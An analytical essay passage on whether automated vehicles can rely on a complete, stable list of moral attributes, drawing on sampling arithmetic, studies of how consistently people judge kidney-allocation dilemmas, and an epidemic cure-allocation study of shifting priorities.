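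Some vehicles are closer to the chess program than others. In the standard classification of automated driving, level 3 vehicles drive themselves only under specified conditions, level 4 vehicles include shuttles and robotaxis that operate in limited areas, and level 5 vehicles can drive anywhere a human could. It is much easier to test whether a list of attributes is complete for a slow shuttle on one campus than for a level 5 car.

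Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen decisions by the shuttle and never need an attribute that isn't on its list. If 0.3% of its decisions did need one, a sample of this size would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the reviewers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. This is evidence that the list is complete, but a shuttle that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still face up to 300 that need a missing attribute. The result also applies only to similar conditions and to attributes those reviewers could notice.

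Nobody can draw a random sample of all the situations that a level 5 car will ever face. Gros and her co-authors cite a related argument by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), that no one can list in advance all the opportunities and obstacles that things in the world may present. They use it to criticise deep learning, but it also seems to count against their own hope for an exhaustive list.

They could answer that a limited number of attributes can cover an unlimited number of situations. Physical harm, for example, includes injuries from machines not yet invented. This is a good reply, but a system can have the right attribute and apply it too narrowly. They mention complaints about robotaxis that did not make room for emergency vehicles. If the software counts physical harm only to people its cameras can see, it will ignore the patient waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

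### The same question two weeks later

A complete list would still need revising if people's moral views changed. Boerstler and colleagues tested how stable such views are by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants answered online in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

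In the larger study, participants departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, and 12–14% of the time for three contested pairs. (The abstract gives 10–18% for contested pairs across both studies, while the discussion gives 10–15%.) A rough calculation from the published averages and spread suggests that a person asked the same contested question twice would give different answers about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

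Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one contested pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. They also changed more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving may pick a different one each time even if their values haven't changed.

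But people's general approach seems to vary too. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers are not enough to fit a model precisely. But for simulated people who followed one rule without exception, the models agreed 88.6% of the time, so imprecise fitting does not explain the remaining gap of nine points.

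In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people, eight features per patient and three to five sessions. On average, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers to repeated pairs, depending on the pair. The half of participants with the most stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or had got tired and stopped reading the other features. In the first case a designer should prefer the later, shorter list of attributes, and in the second the earlier one.

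Instability isn't limited to decisions about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer on whether someone should make the sacrifice. The same researchers' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) reports that these dilemmas did not stand out from other moral questionnaires, so their difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 people that which of two acts people judge to be morally better can also depend on how researchers ask.

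These experiments measure the stability of people's choices, but their lists of attributes may be more stable. People can hesitate between a patient with children and one who has waited longer while always believing that both facts matter. Neither kidney study asked people to name the attributes afresh in each session. A simple test would be to ask the same people to list the attributes without prompts twice, two weeks apart, and compare the lists.

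### When circumstances change the priorities

People may also change their priorities for good reasons. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams et al., 2023) discusses Memorial Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital whose staff could not evacuate all their patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff moved from favouring the most vulnerable patients to seeking the greatest overall benefit, a change that a survey on the first day would have missed.

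Chen and colleagues studied such shifts with an imaginary epidemic and a limited supply of a cure. They asked 33 online workers 20 questions each. Every question offered two plans for distributing the cure over three phases and showed how many people in each of six groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The researchers represented each person's preferences with the formula

R = Σᵢ wᵢ min(xᵢ, cᵢ)

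Here xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight, and cᵢ is the point after which further cures for that group add nothing to the score.

On average, participants prioritized caregivers when few people had been cured. As more people were cured, the elderly and those who had followed public-health advice became more important. Military personnel started slightly ahead of essential workers and people with medical conditions, but fell to last place. With so few participants, Chen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Their formula also guarantees some of the pattern, because any group with a positive weight must eventually stop gaining. The evidence that priorities changed comes more from which groups stopped gaining first, and from participants' written reasons, which the researchers found consistent with the models.

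People's priorities can change even when their values are stable. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 until 40% of them are cured, and the elderly have a weight of 2 until 90% of them are. Caregivers come first at the start and the elderly come first later, although the formula stays the same. To capture this policy, the list must include how many people in each group have already been cured. A designer who lists only facts about individual patients, such as age and health, will mistake the consistent policy for a change in values.

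### What revising the list can repair

Gros and her co-authors, like Aliman and Kester, propose a feedback loop in which researchers and regulators keep revising the attributes as values and laws change. This process can add a missing attribute once somebody notices the omission.

But a revision can also respond to noise. Suppose 100 people answer a contested question twice, and 20 of them change their answers, with each change equally likely to go in either direction. Support for one option will typically move by four or five percentage points, and sometimes by nine, though nobody's values have changed. Researchers can guard against this by repeating questions before each revision and ignoring shifts no larger than those repetition alone produces.

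When a person's preference really changes, someone still has to decide whether the change should count. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. They would want it to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. Choices don't show which of these caused a change, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

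A feedback loop also depends on who complains. A passenger who arrives late knows it and can object, but a pedestrian who gets slightly less room than others may never find out. Omissions that harm such people could remain through many rounds of revision unless someone looks for them, for example by comparing how much room the vehicle leaves for different groups. Even when the loop works, a revision doesn't help the people harmed before it.
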